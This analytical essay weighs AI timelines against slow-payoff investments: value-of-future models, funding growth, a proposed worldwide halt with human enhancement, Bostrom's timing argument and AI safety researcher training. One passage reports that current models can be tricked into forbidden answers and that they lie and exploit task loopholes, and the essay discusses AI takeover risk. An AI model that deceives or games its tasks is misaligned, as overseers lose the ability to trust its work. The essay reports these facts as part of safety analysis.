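Leverage can also favour later arrival. A January 2026 Forethought research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill compares scenarios in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. Full automation could come somewhat before transformative AI.

Taylor and MacAskill separate two ways of improving the long-term future. People can reduce the risk that AI takes over, or they can make the future better if it doesn't, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding takeover and *K* the value of the future if humanity does avoid it, on a scale where 0 is a future after takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. If someone's work raises these from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁, the gain is

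(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The gain from reducing takeover risk depends on *K*₀, the value of the future that the work helps to save. The gain from improving that future depends on the chance of surviving to enjoy it. Arguments for concentrating on early arrival usually compare only how far people can reduce the risk, *P*₁ − *P*₀.

To estimate *K*₀ for each date, Taylor and MacAskill assumed that almost all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible. They listed four things that have to go right, and they each estimated the probability of each one, assuming AI does not take over and the earlier ones go right.

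| What has to go right | Taylor: 2027 | Taylor: 2035 | Taylor: 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | MacAskill: 2035 | MacAskill: 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
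| They reflect well and can strike bargains | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's first figure is a 76% chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power, based on her estimates for 2027. She gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining enough power to overcome every rival, and China 10%. She puts the risk of extreme concentration at 22% if the United States dominates and about 50% if China does, for a combined risk of about 24%. By 2035, she thinks the risk under US dominance will have fallen to 10%, because AI will probably improve more gradually and institutions will be better prepared. She puts that risk lower still by 2045, but she also gives China a 50% chance of dominating, which cancels the improvement.

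Taylor and MacAskill therefore both rate the middle date, 2035, highest. If AI comes in 2027, rapid change could let a few people seize power or fix hastily chosen values in place. If it comes in 2045, they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence. But they rate 2045 below 2035 for largely different reasons. Most of Taylor's drop comes from the last row of the table, where she worries that AI will spread ideas that corrupt people's values. Most of MacAskill's comes from the row above, where he doubts that those in power will have good enough values. Taylor's 2045 figures also multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14. Correcting this makes her 2035 future worth about 1.75 times her 2045 one, instead of 1.93 times, but doesn't change the order.

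The future is worth about 30% more if AI comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027 on Taylor's numbers, and about 50% more on MacAskill's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if AI comes in 2035 should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case. Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could plausibly reduce the risk by that much more if AI comes in 2027.

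Taylor and MacAskill think funders probably can't achieve more with their money if transformative AI arrives early. It would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by 2027, because it takes time to start projects and train researchers. With a 2035 arrival, funders could increase their grants gradually. They might also have longer to hire human-level AI systems, under human control, to do safety research, and money could buy far more of that labour than of human labour. For people working to improve the future if humanity avoids takeover, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend planning for dates such as 2045, because survival is more likely if AI comes later. They are unsure whether there will be more to gain by then, since safety specialists would understand the problems better but would probably have less influence over whoever was building the AI.

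Their advice supports some slow investments more than others. They say outreach to school and university students, support for politicians in junior offices, and building an AI safety community in China are worth more if AI comes later. A funder planning for 2035 could also pay for doctorates. But a germline programme started now would finish after the latest date they considered.

Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in their numbers. Taylor calls several of hers illegible guesses, and MacAskill says he is particularly unconfident about the last row. Both first expected the future to be worth most if AI came late, but changed their minds while making the estimates. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made 2027 the best date. They think the estimates matter less than their conceptual point that planners must ask what kind of future they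 would be saving, as well as how much they can reduce the risk.

That point holds despite the weak numbers, but it may not change many decisions about takeover risk. A factor of 1.3 to 1.5 is small compared with the threefold leverage that Levin considers for early effort. Resources would probably have to grow a lot in the meantime for later arrival to be the better target for this work.

### How long resources can keep growing

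Taylor and MacAskill say that the resources of effective altruism, a movement that funds much work on AI safety, have grown by about 10–25% a year. They find it not implausible that this will continue for another ten or twenty years. If it did, resources would be about 2.1 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and about 5.6 to 55 times as large in 2045.

Because the range is so wide, the evidence behind the growth rates is important. In a footnote to Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter edition of the note, Taylor and MacAskill cite Benjamin Todd's estimate that the movement's membership grew by 10–20% a year between 2015 and 2020. The higher end of their range of growth rates is based on money committed by donors, which rose from $10 billion by 2015 to $46 billion by 2021. Of the later total, $16.5 billion came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange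 that collapsed in 2022. Without FTX, the footnote gives growth of 24% a year, but that seems to count five years of growth between 2015 and 2021 instead of six. Over six years the rate would be about 20%, which cuts the multiple over eighteen years from 48 to about 26.

FTX also shows how uneven growth can be. More than a third of the committed money disappeared with one company, and at 24% growth a year it would take about two years to make up the loss. According to the note, planners can allow for such risks by using a lower growth rate. For example, if a movement grows by 15% a year but has a 5% chance each year of collapsing completely, its expected growth is about 9% a year. After eighteen years, its expected size is about five times what it was, instead of twelve, and that average includes a 60% chance that nothing is left.

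Growth at the top of the range can't continue for long. The $29.5 billion that remained without FTX would become about $1.6 trillion after eighteen years at 25%, far more than any charitable foundation has. In 2014 Ord expected recruitment to level off once a movement had reached the people who were easiest to persuade. He also warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumed that work on a problem would keep growing exponentially until the answer was needed, which he thought was probably unrealistic. If growth runs at 25% for ten years and then stops, resources end up about nine times as large, which is still a big gain but much less than the 55 times that eighteen years of growth would produce.

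Growth also has to outweigh the hazard rate *h*, the chance each year that transformative AI arrives. If resources grow by a fraction *g* each year and are useful only before it arrives, another year of growth is worthwhile when (1 + *g*)(1 − *h*) is greater than 1. Growth has to exceed 5.3% a year at a hazard of 5%, and 11.1% at a hazard of 10%. Growth from recruitment, at 10–25% a year, is well above the first threshold and usually above the second. Ord assumed that money in the stock market grows by a few percent a year after inflation, which is below both. Compounding is therefore a good reason to recruit and train people while they are easy to find, but a much weaker reason to save money, unless the money will buy much more later, as it might if funders could hire capable AI.

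The calculation also assumes that a unit of resources does as much good in a larger field. If returns are logarithmic and the total work on a problem grows 55-fold, each unit does about 1/55 as much good, so someone whose own resources also grew 55-fold gains nothing. Taylor and MacAskill expect governments and other funders to take the risk more seriously if AI comes late. Growth therefore helps most when it brings in people and money that wouldn't otherwise have gone to the problem, or when it produces things later funders can't easily buy, such as experienced research supervisors.

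### How much slow work to fund

Diminishing returns are a better reason to spread effort than avoiding regret. Ord counts choosing the plan that minimises regret, instead of the one that does the most good, among the common mistakes people make about timelines. But the hundredth project aimed at 2028 will probably add less than the first good one aimed at 2040. Cotton-Barratt also thought that an unusually good opportunity in one kind of work is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. The case for concentrating on early arrival doesn't refute this, so a funder who rejects every slow project without looking at it is very likely making a mistake.

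The right amount is much harder to work out, as a simple model shows. Suppose a funder gives early arrival a 30% chance and late arrival 70%, each project helps in only one case, and returns are logarithmic in both. If nobody else will fund either kind of work, she should give 30% of her money to early arrival and 70% to late. If success in the early case is worth three times as much, the shares become 56% and 44%. If success is instead worth the same in both cases, but later funders will spend more than about 2.3 times her budget on late-arrival work, she should put all her money into early arrival.

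That last result holds only for work that can wait. A twenty-year programme has to start now to be ready by 2046, and more money later can't make up for a late start. The case for funding it today is therefore just as strong if later funders are rich. That case depends on how likely transformative AI is to arrive after the programme finishes and how much good the programme would do then.

More detailed models disagree too, although they address how fast to spend money rather than how much should go to slow projects. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and up to 35% in some cases. Funders were spending at most 3% at the time. In the model behind *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate stays at or below 5% even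 with an aggressive timeline, but its author says the model is wrong. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* says a mixture of time horizons is probably best, but it cites Cotton-Barratt for how to balance them, so it adds no independent evidence.

A reader of Delaney's post suggested a more practical approach: making a table with specific projects as rows and arrival dates as columns, then filling in a rough estimate of leverage for each combination, even if only high, medium or low. Comparing that table with where people and money go now would show which good slow projects lack funding. Filling it in would require knowing how long each project takes.

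## The case for halting AI and using the years gained

Funders who spread their effort across early and late arrival treat the date of transformative AI as something to forecast, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to delay it through a worldwide ban on frontier AI development. They want people to use the years gained for slow work, above all making some humans much smarter.

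The ban is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a more demanding milestone than transformative AI, but an effective ban would probably delay both.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter humans

The plan is a response to the alignment problem, which is how to build AI that pursues the aims its makers intended. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the problem looks solvable in principle but that today's researchers are nowhere near solving it. They also doubt these researchers could tell a real solution from one that merely looked right. They point out that alchemists kept fooling themselves about turning lead into gold. Scientists usually survive such mistakes and learn from them, but Yudkowsky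 and Soares expect the first serious mistake with superintelligence to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares want alignment research done by humans enhanced to be one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann. Such researchers would notice their own rationalisations and expect a design to work only when it really would. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer enhanced humans to AI researchers because an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. Enhanced humans would have the same kind of brain and basic motives as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such a group might try to seize power, so they want its members to be visibly altruistic and to work in a well-designed institution.

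Germline enhancement has a lag of about twenty-five years, and Yudkowsky and Soares want the new researchers to then have years or decades to work on alignment. If a programme started in 2027 and its researchers needed fifteen years, they would finish in 2067. Yudkowsky and Soares say enhancement is no answer to AI that arrives in 2028 or 2032, and that it can't run alongside AI development. Even if medical AI produced enhanced researchers early, they probably couldn't solve alignment and build a safe superintelligence under the time pressure of an arms race. The first step is therefore to shut down the companies at the frontier.

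They are much more committed to the shutdown than to enhancement. They are very uncertain whether enhancement would work, describe it as the most promising of several options, and invite people who dislike it to support the shutdown anyway. But they think humanity needs some way out, because no ban can last forever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another supplement to the book, predicts that researchers would eventually find much more efficient ways to build AI, or that someone would evade the ban. They also don't want a permanent ban, because they hope a wiser civilisation will one day build superintelligence safely.

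### How much time a halt could provide

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four MIRI researchers draft a treaty that could provide time for slow-payoff investments (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train AI and ban research that advances towards superintelligence, potentially for decades.

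The time gained from a halt depends on who takes part. By one estimate, if the United States paused alone, it would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it would last perhaps a couple of years. Neither is long enough even to retrain someone from a neighbouring subject, so only a worldwide halt can give slow investments the time they need.

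Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- an alignment field that has been solving problems successfully for years
- a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously

They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They also think governments will want years, if not longer, to deal with unemployment and concentrated power. Most of this is slow work on research and institutions. The main text doesn't mention human enhancement, so a government could support the treaty without accepting the rest of Yudkowsky and Soares's plan.

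*A Narrow Path*, another plan for avoiding extinction from AI, aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. It would also use that time for slow investments. One phase builds international institutions that can withstand geopolitical rivalry, and the next develops a science of measuring intelligence and methods for engineering AI that is safe by design. Its summary of these phases doesn't include human enhancement, which would be hard to fit into twenty years.

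A July essay by Kokotajlo and his co-authors calls for spreading the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Of the four slow investments, only germline enhancement takes much longer than a decade to pay off, so the case for a halt lasting decades depends heavily on whether unenhanced researchers can solve alignment.

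### What a pause is for

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen works on germline enhancement and regrets not starting a decade ago, when he was working on alignment. His *FAQ* (2026) answers the objection that AGI will come too soon for this work to help. He uses "AGI" to mean AI that would probably be able to take over the world soon after its creation, a narrower category than transformative AI.

He considers a halt a top priority but asks what should happen during it. He thinks the pause is wasted unless there is progress on something that could remove the danger for good. He compares such a pause to bailing out a leaking boat without patching the hull, while new leaks keep appearing.

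Suppose there is only one lasting way out, it will be ready in thirty-five years, and the halt will collapse after thirty. Governments could close the five-year gap by making the halt last longer, or researchers could close it by finishing sooner. Benson-Tilsen concludes that bringing the way out forward by a year is worth as much as extending the halt by a year. This is exactly true only if there is a single way out, since a longer halt would also help any others.

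Benson-Tilsen also thinks enhancement is worth funding without a pause, because AGI may take long enough to arrive on its own. He concedes that germline work is almost useless if AGI comes within fifteen years, but he argues against being more than about 80% confident that it will. He thinks current AI is much worse than people at learning from few examples and at forming good new concepts, and that it gets most of its ability by imitating human work. Ord's forecast puts the chance of AGI within fifteen years well below 80%, while Kokotajlo's puts it close to 80%. Benson-Tilsen adds that so few people work on speeding up enhancement that one more would matter a great deal, and he contrasts being the third person working on it with being the 3,000th working on AI safety.

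Benson-Tilsen and MIRI agree that alignment is extremely hard and that stopping AI should be a priority. They disagree about whether human enhancement can reduce the danger without a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares also want more money for enhancement now, but mainly to produce people who can solve alignment, and their plan requires the race to stop first. Benson-Tilsen thinks enhanced people could also help by designing a stronger ban, finding better methods of enhancement, improving how society makes decisions, or solving the material problems that tempt people to take risks with AI. If AI comes late even without a halt, they could help bring one about. This is a good argument if AI arrives in the 2060s, but it doesn't help if the race ends in six years.

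They also differ over what higher intelligence would achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that sufficiently enhanced researchers would stop being systematically overconfident. Benson-Tilsen suspects that wisdom, sanity and philosophical insight are even harder to increase than intelligence. He therefore wants the technology to be available to many parents, so that some of their children have these other qualities by chance. If he is right, a small team of geniuses may not be enough, and the halt might have to last until the technology had spread.

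### How hard alignment is and how long a halt would hold

The evidence that alignment is hard doesn't show that it needs enhanced researchers. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick the best models into giving forbidden answers, and models lie and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. These failures show that current methods are unreliable, but not whether the remedy is five more years of ordinary research or a smarter generation of researchers. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. That is alarming, but Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. Nobody has tested whether people beyond Einstein's level would make the kind of progress that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for.

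A halt would also have to hold as AI methods improve. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, but they say the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that rate continued, a system that needs a hundred times the limit today would fit under it in just over four years. A single advance can also bring a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some research too, which means a forty-year halt would require governments to suppress certain ideas for forty years.

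The earlier hazard-rate formula shows how much a halt's durability matters. At a hazard of 5% a year, the chance that transformative AI has not arrived after forty years is 13%. A halt that cuts the hazard to 3% raises that chance to 30%, and one that cuts it to 1% raises it to 67%. Even a partly effective halt could therefore more than double the chance that enhancement finishes in time, but only a very strict one would make finishing in time likely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist and that its enforcement might fail.

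### What delay costs people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects that people will also die while we wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent many deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. On those assumptions, launching it immediately gives them more expected years than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it extended the average remaining life by only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

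Bostrom then asks how long people should wait for superintelligence to become safer. If *p* is the risk of extinction when it launches after *t* years, the expected number of years left to someone alive today is

40 × (1 − e^(−*t*/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−*t*/40) × (1 − *p*)

The first part is the years people live while waiting for the launch, and the second is the years they can expect afterwards, allowing for the chance of dying before the launch or because of it. The best length of wait depends on how risky a launch would be today and how quickly safety work reduces that risk.

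| Yearly fall in risk | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |

(Bostrom prints 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but his formula gives 31.4.)

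These figures are a strong argument against a halt lasting decades for someone who puts the risk at 20%. They are less of a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect risk to stay very high for decades and then fall sharply once enhanced researchers solve alignment. Suppose the risk is 95% today and would be 10% after forty years. Bostrom's formula then gives people an expected 70 years if we launch now and about 490 if we wait, even though nearly two-thirds of them die during the wait. Waiting is better if today's risk exceeds about 65%. If today's risk is already 10%, launching now gives 1,260 years, far more than waiting. So even if only people alive today count, the disagreement is mostly about how dangerous superintelligence would be and whether the slow work would succeed.

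In Benson-Tilsen's comparison, Bostrom's objection also favours finishing enhancement a year sooner over extending a pause by a year. The two may be equally good at preventing extinction, but the longer pause makes everyone wait another year for the benefits of AI.

Others reject counting only people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom leaves out future generations, ignores what most people want, and says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. A commenter under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Another replies that falling birth rates and everyday spending suggest most people care much more about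 living relatives than about distant descendants. Bostrom says he wouldn't endorse the focus on people alive today as the whole of ethics, and his paper makes no policy recommendation. Anyone who gives substantial weight to future generations should accept a longer delay for the same reduction in risk.

Medical progress could also reduce what people lose by waiting. Bostrom says that if people became confident that new treatments would soon slow age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for fifty years, because most people alive today could still expect to see it. The MIRI treaty would allow specialised AI for safe uses, so AI could still help medical research.

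Bostrom also worries, on practical grounds, that a pause could drive AI development into secret or military projects, require a powerful system of control, or become permanent. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarianism, but they think the current race creates more, because it could leave ten people or fewer in control of superintelligence.

Bostrom tentatively favours moving quickly until AGI is possible and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, when researchers could study the actual system. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, and that a dangerous system is harder to control once it exists. Bostrom's pause would also be too short for most slow investments to pay off if they started during it, so the researchers, regulators and verification tools it relied on would have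 to be nearly ready when it began.

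## How long it takes to train researchers

When researchers need to start training depends on what they already know and what job they are training for. Someone with a technical background can run experiments under supervision after a few months. Learning to choose research problems takes years, and learning to train others takes longer.

| Stage | Time | What people can do by the end |
|---|---|---|
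| Recruitment | Weeks for a working researcher, about four years for a new undergraduate | Begin research training |
| Short fellowship | 3 months | Complete a supervised project |
| Apprenticeship in a research team | 2–3 years | Run their own projects |
| Doctorate, instead of an apprenticeship | 4–8 years | Run their own projects |
| Independent work | 2–4 years | Choose good problems and judge other people's work |
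| Mentoring | 3 years or more per trainee | Produce new independent researchers |

The range for a doctorate comes from the economist Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2001). The fellowship figure is the length of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced ones. The other durations are rough estimates. Together, these figures imply that someone who already does similar research could be training others four to seven years after starting a fellowship. Someone starting a doctorate would need six to twelve years, and a new undergraduate ten to sixteen.

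If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2029, people who take a fellowship in 2027 will have finished it, and most could have finished a two-year apprenticeship too. Doctoral students who start in 2027 may have published a few papers, but hardly any 2027 recruits will be training others. A funder worried about early arrival should therefore look for people who can already do research, and could also pay for research managers, as MATS does, to free up today's mentors.

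### What a three-month fellowship achieves

According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, 446 fellows took part in MATS in its first four years and co-authored more than 150 papers. About 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research. Each fellow in summer 2026 received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel.

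These results don't show how much difference the fellowship made. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers, and many people who pass that selection would do well anyway. *An Evaluation of The Mellon Mays Undergraduate Fellowship's Effect on PhD Production* addresses the same problem by examining how many fellows in a programme for minority students would have earned doctorates without it. The fellows completed doctorates at high rates, but the programme had picked them for their interest and potential. If half of the 446 MATS fellows would have entered AI safety anyway, and 80% did, MATS added about 134 people to the field. If 70% would have, it added about 45.

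In a 2025 survey answered by 123 MATS alumni, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The last three together were mentioned more than twice as often as skills, so much of the benefit probably comes from helping nearly ready researchers find a job or a supervisor, which can happen within months.

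Research takes longer to appear. Among respondents from cohorts 4.0 to 6.1, 79% had published something since the fellowship, compared with 36% from the two newest cohorts. Some of that gap may be because successful alumni are more likely to stay in touch and answer surveys, but newer alumni have also had less time to publish.

Some trainees may make AI more capable instead of safer. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* lists three alumni under capabilities work. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its general abilities. The 2025 survey doesn't show how common this is. It puts 83–100% of each cohort's respondents at AI safety organisations and 50–100% at frontier AI companies, so the categories must overlap, and many of the people at those companies may be doing safety research. Some would have joined the companies without MATS. We would need to know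 how many people the programme moved in each direction to tell whether it is harmful on balance.

### How many researchers there are and what limits their number

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people work on technical AI safety and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy. Its author listed the organisations in the field and guessed the size of each from team pages, LinkedIn and published research. The author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100, respectively.

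On those numbers, the technical field grew by about 26% a year. A curve fitted to the years since 2010 gives 21%, but it assumes that every organisation has always been its present size. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company began. This makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow. The 26% figure may be too high, because the 2022 count covered fewer organisations.

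The fivefold rise in governance work is harder to believe. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for nearly 300 of the 500 people, so either their staff roughly tripled in three years or the earlier count missed many of them. But the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar also rose, from 45 to more than 300.

The current totals may also be too low. A commenter noticed that the author had revised the figures for past years upwards and suggested that the true current number might be 50–100% higher than the count. The author replied that a change of method explained part of the revision. Another commenter estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30–40% a year. If the number of capability researchers grew by 35% a year and the number of technical safety researchers by 21%, the ratio of safety to capability researchers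 would fall by about two-thirds in ten years.

There seem to be enough applicants to train more researchers. For summer 2026, about 600 applicants to the MATS fellowship reached the stage where mentors chose their fellows, or five for every offer. There were about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so doubling the intake would require many more mentors or more fellows per mentor. Not all of the other 480 applicants would have made good researchers, but a programme with more mentors could have taken on some of them.

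A shortage of jobs could soon be a limit too. At 21% growth, a technical field of 600 people adds about 126 posts a year, or up to about 250 if the true headcount is twice as large. MATS planned a second cohort for autumn 2026, and two cohorts of 120 could fill nearly all 250, before counting graduates of other programmes. But some fellows already have jobs or return to a doctorate, and departures create vacancies. The high share of alumni working in AI safety also suggests that most have found posts so far.

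The evidence on funding is harder to interpret. In the 2025 survey, 77% of respondents from cohorts 4.0 to 6.1 had received funding since the fellowship, but only 25% from later cohorts had. Grants may have become scarcer, or more of the recent alumni may have gone straight into salaried jobs. The later cohorts had also had less time to apply, and MATS counted missing answers as no funding.

### Whether more money produces more researchers

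Research spending equals the number of researchers multiplied by what each one costs. Romer uses this equation to explain why a bigger budget may buy little extra research. If a funder spends 20% more on salaries but pay per researcher rises by 15%, the funder can hire only about 4% more researchers.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in American wage data and found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in defence-related fields. Between 1980 and 1984, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of GDP. He estimated that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. He concluded that conventional estimates of how well research subsidies work may be 30–50% too high. He also thought the subsidies reduced private research, since companies without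 government money had to pay the higher wages too.

His data covered 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not for mining, civil, industrial or chemical engineers, who did little defence work. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore a less likely explanation for the result. But his estimates mostly reflect the short run. Higher pay may persuade students to enter a field, but they take years to join the workforce.

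The AI safety field is small compared with the pool of programmers and scientists it recruits from, so a few hundred extra junior posts would probably have little effect on pay. But experienced mentors take more than a year to train, so a funder who offers them higher salaries may mostly move them from one organisation to another.

Persuading established scientists to change subject is also expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) found from data on American medical research grants that it took substantial funding to get a scientist to work on even slightly different topics. The extra cost may still be worthwhile, since more productive scientists seemed to pursue the targeted grants.

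Paying for training increases the supply of researchers more directly. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016), in *Training the Scientific Workforce*, found that when American biomedical departments received more government-funded traineeships and fellowships, their total graduate enrolment rose, so they were not just moving existing students onto new grants.

Ordinary research funding also produces some new researchers. Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?*, studied doctoral dissertations on energy technologies from 1980 to 2020. To find funding changes that didn't simply follow scientific promise, they compared what the US Department of Energy requested for each technology with what Congress gave it, and used the part of the difference they couldn't predict. They estimated that a 1% increase in accumulated funding leads to 0.2–0.4% more dissertations.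 At that rate, doubling the funding would produce 15–32% more.

This works out at $3–6 million for each extra dissertation, but that money also pays for research, so the figure isn't the cost of a doctorate alone. The results are preliminary, and Dugoua and colleagues were still asking for advice on whether their method was convincing.

Recruiting abroad can increase supply faster than waiting for local students. Romer reports that between 1986 and 1995, the number of natural science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded each year to US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number awarded to others doubled from about 4,500 to 9,000. Fewer students may now come from abroad. AAU, an association of American research universities, reports that international applications to doctoral programmes fell by 21% in a year. Applications from domestic students rose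 by 3%, but universities cut their admissions as well.

The most famous attempt to increase the supply of scientists is the National Defense Education Act, which the United States passed in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The Hamilton Project credits the Act's fellowships, together with National Science Foundation fellowships and higher research spending, with drawing many young Americans into science. That may be right, but all three grew at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the Act did alone. Flattau, Bracken and colleagues (2005), in *The National Defense Education Act of 1958*, examined four of the Act's ten main provisions for the White House. They concluded only that these four provisions contributed to general upward trends and helped students from a wider range of incomes finish college. Their findings are weak evidence of how many extra scientists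 a similar law would produce today.

### What happened when a research budget doubled

Congress increased the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of basic biological research in the United States, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. After inflation, research funding rose by 76%. Growth then stopped, and by 2007 the budget was worth 6.6% less than in 2004. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examines how this affected researchers.

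Senior scientists run the laboratories, while students and postdocs (researchers with doctorates in temporary posts) do most of the practical work. When funding rose quickly, laboratories hired postdocs, but the number of senior scientists barely changed. Many of the new postdocs looked for permanent posts after growth had ended. The success rate of first-time applicants for the main NIH grant fell from 20.5% in 2003 to 14.7% in 2006. About three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs in the 1970s, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected that no more than 20–30% of the larger group in the 2000s would find academic research posts.

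A shortage of senior posts can also delay independence. The average age at which scientists won their first main NIH grant rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005. Freeman and Van Reenen don't attribute this rise to the doubling of the NIH's budget, because older scientists had been gaining an advantage for decades. A similar delay in AI safety could extend a training programme that now takes ten years to nearly eighteen.

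Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that the doubling increased scientific output. The number of American biomedical publications kept growing at a steady rate. An earlier study they cite compared scientists who narrowly won NIH grants between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed, and found that the grants had only a small effect on publications, though a larger one for younger scientists. (MATS ranks its applicants and keeps a waiting list, so it could make a similar comparison.) Freeman and Van Reenen acknowledge that they can't tell what would have happened without the doubling, and that counting papers may miss improvements in quality.

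They think slower growth would have produced more research for the same money, because disruption rises faster than the rate of expansion. Opening five laboratories at once, for example, is probably more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If an AI safety programme grows too fast, mentors could similarly spend less time on each trainee and then rely on poorly trained people to teach the next group. But if transformative AI arrives soon, a funder who spreads an expansion over fifteen years to protect quality may have few of the extra researchers when they are needed.

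Freeman and Van Reenen also recommend favouring younger researchers over equally good older ones, because they have longer to use what they learn. The chance of transformative AI weakens this argument. Without transformative AI, a researcher with 35 working years left has 2.3 times as long to use their training as one with 15. If transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and researchers' work is useful only until it does, the younger researcher can expect about 16 useful years and the older one about 10, a ratio of about 1.5. If the chance is 10% a year, the ratio is only about 1.2.

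### How quickly mentors can multiply

Long training programmes look most attractive when the people they produce train others. If 100 mentors each produced one new mentor every four years, and the new mentors did the same, there would be 200 after four years and 3,200 after twenty. Four years is fast, and more realistic for people who already have research experience than for new doctoral students. If training each new mentor took ten years instead, there would be only 400 after twenty.

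Some mentors also leave. If each mentor produces *b* new mentors every four years, and a share *s* of existing mentors stays for the whole period, the number of mentors is multiplied by *b* + *s* every four years. When 10% leave each year, *s* is about 0.66. The table shows the effect of these departures, and the results if only half as many trainees become mentors or if there are only 500 posts.

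| Assumptions | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 12 | Year 16 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new mentor each, nobody leaves | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| One new mentor each, 10% leave a year | 166 | 274 | 454 | 752 | 1,246 |
| Half a new mentor each, 10% leave a year | 116 | 134 | 155 | 179 | 207 |
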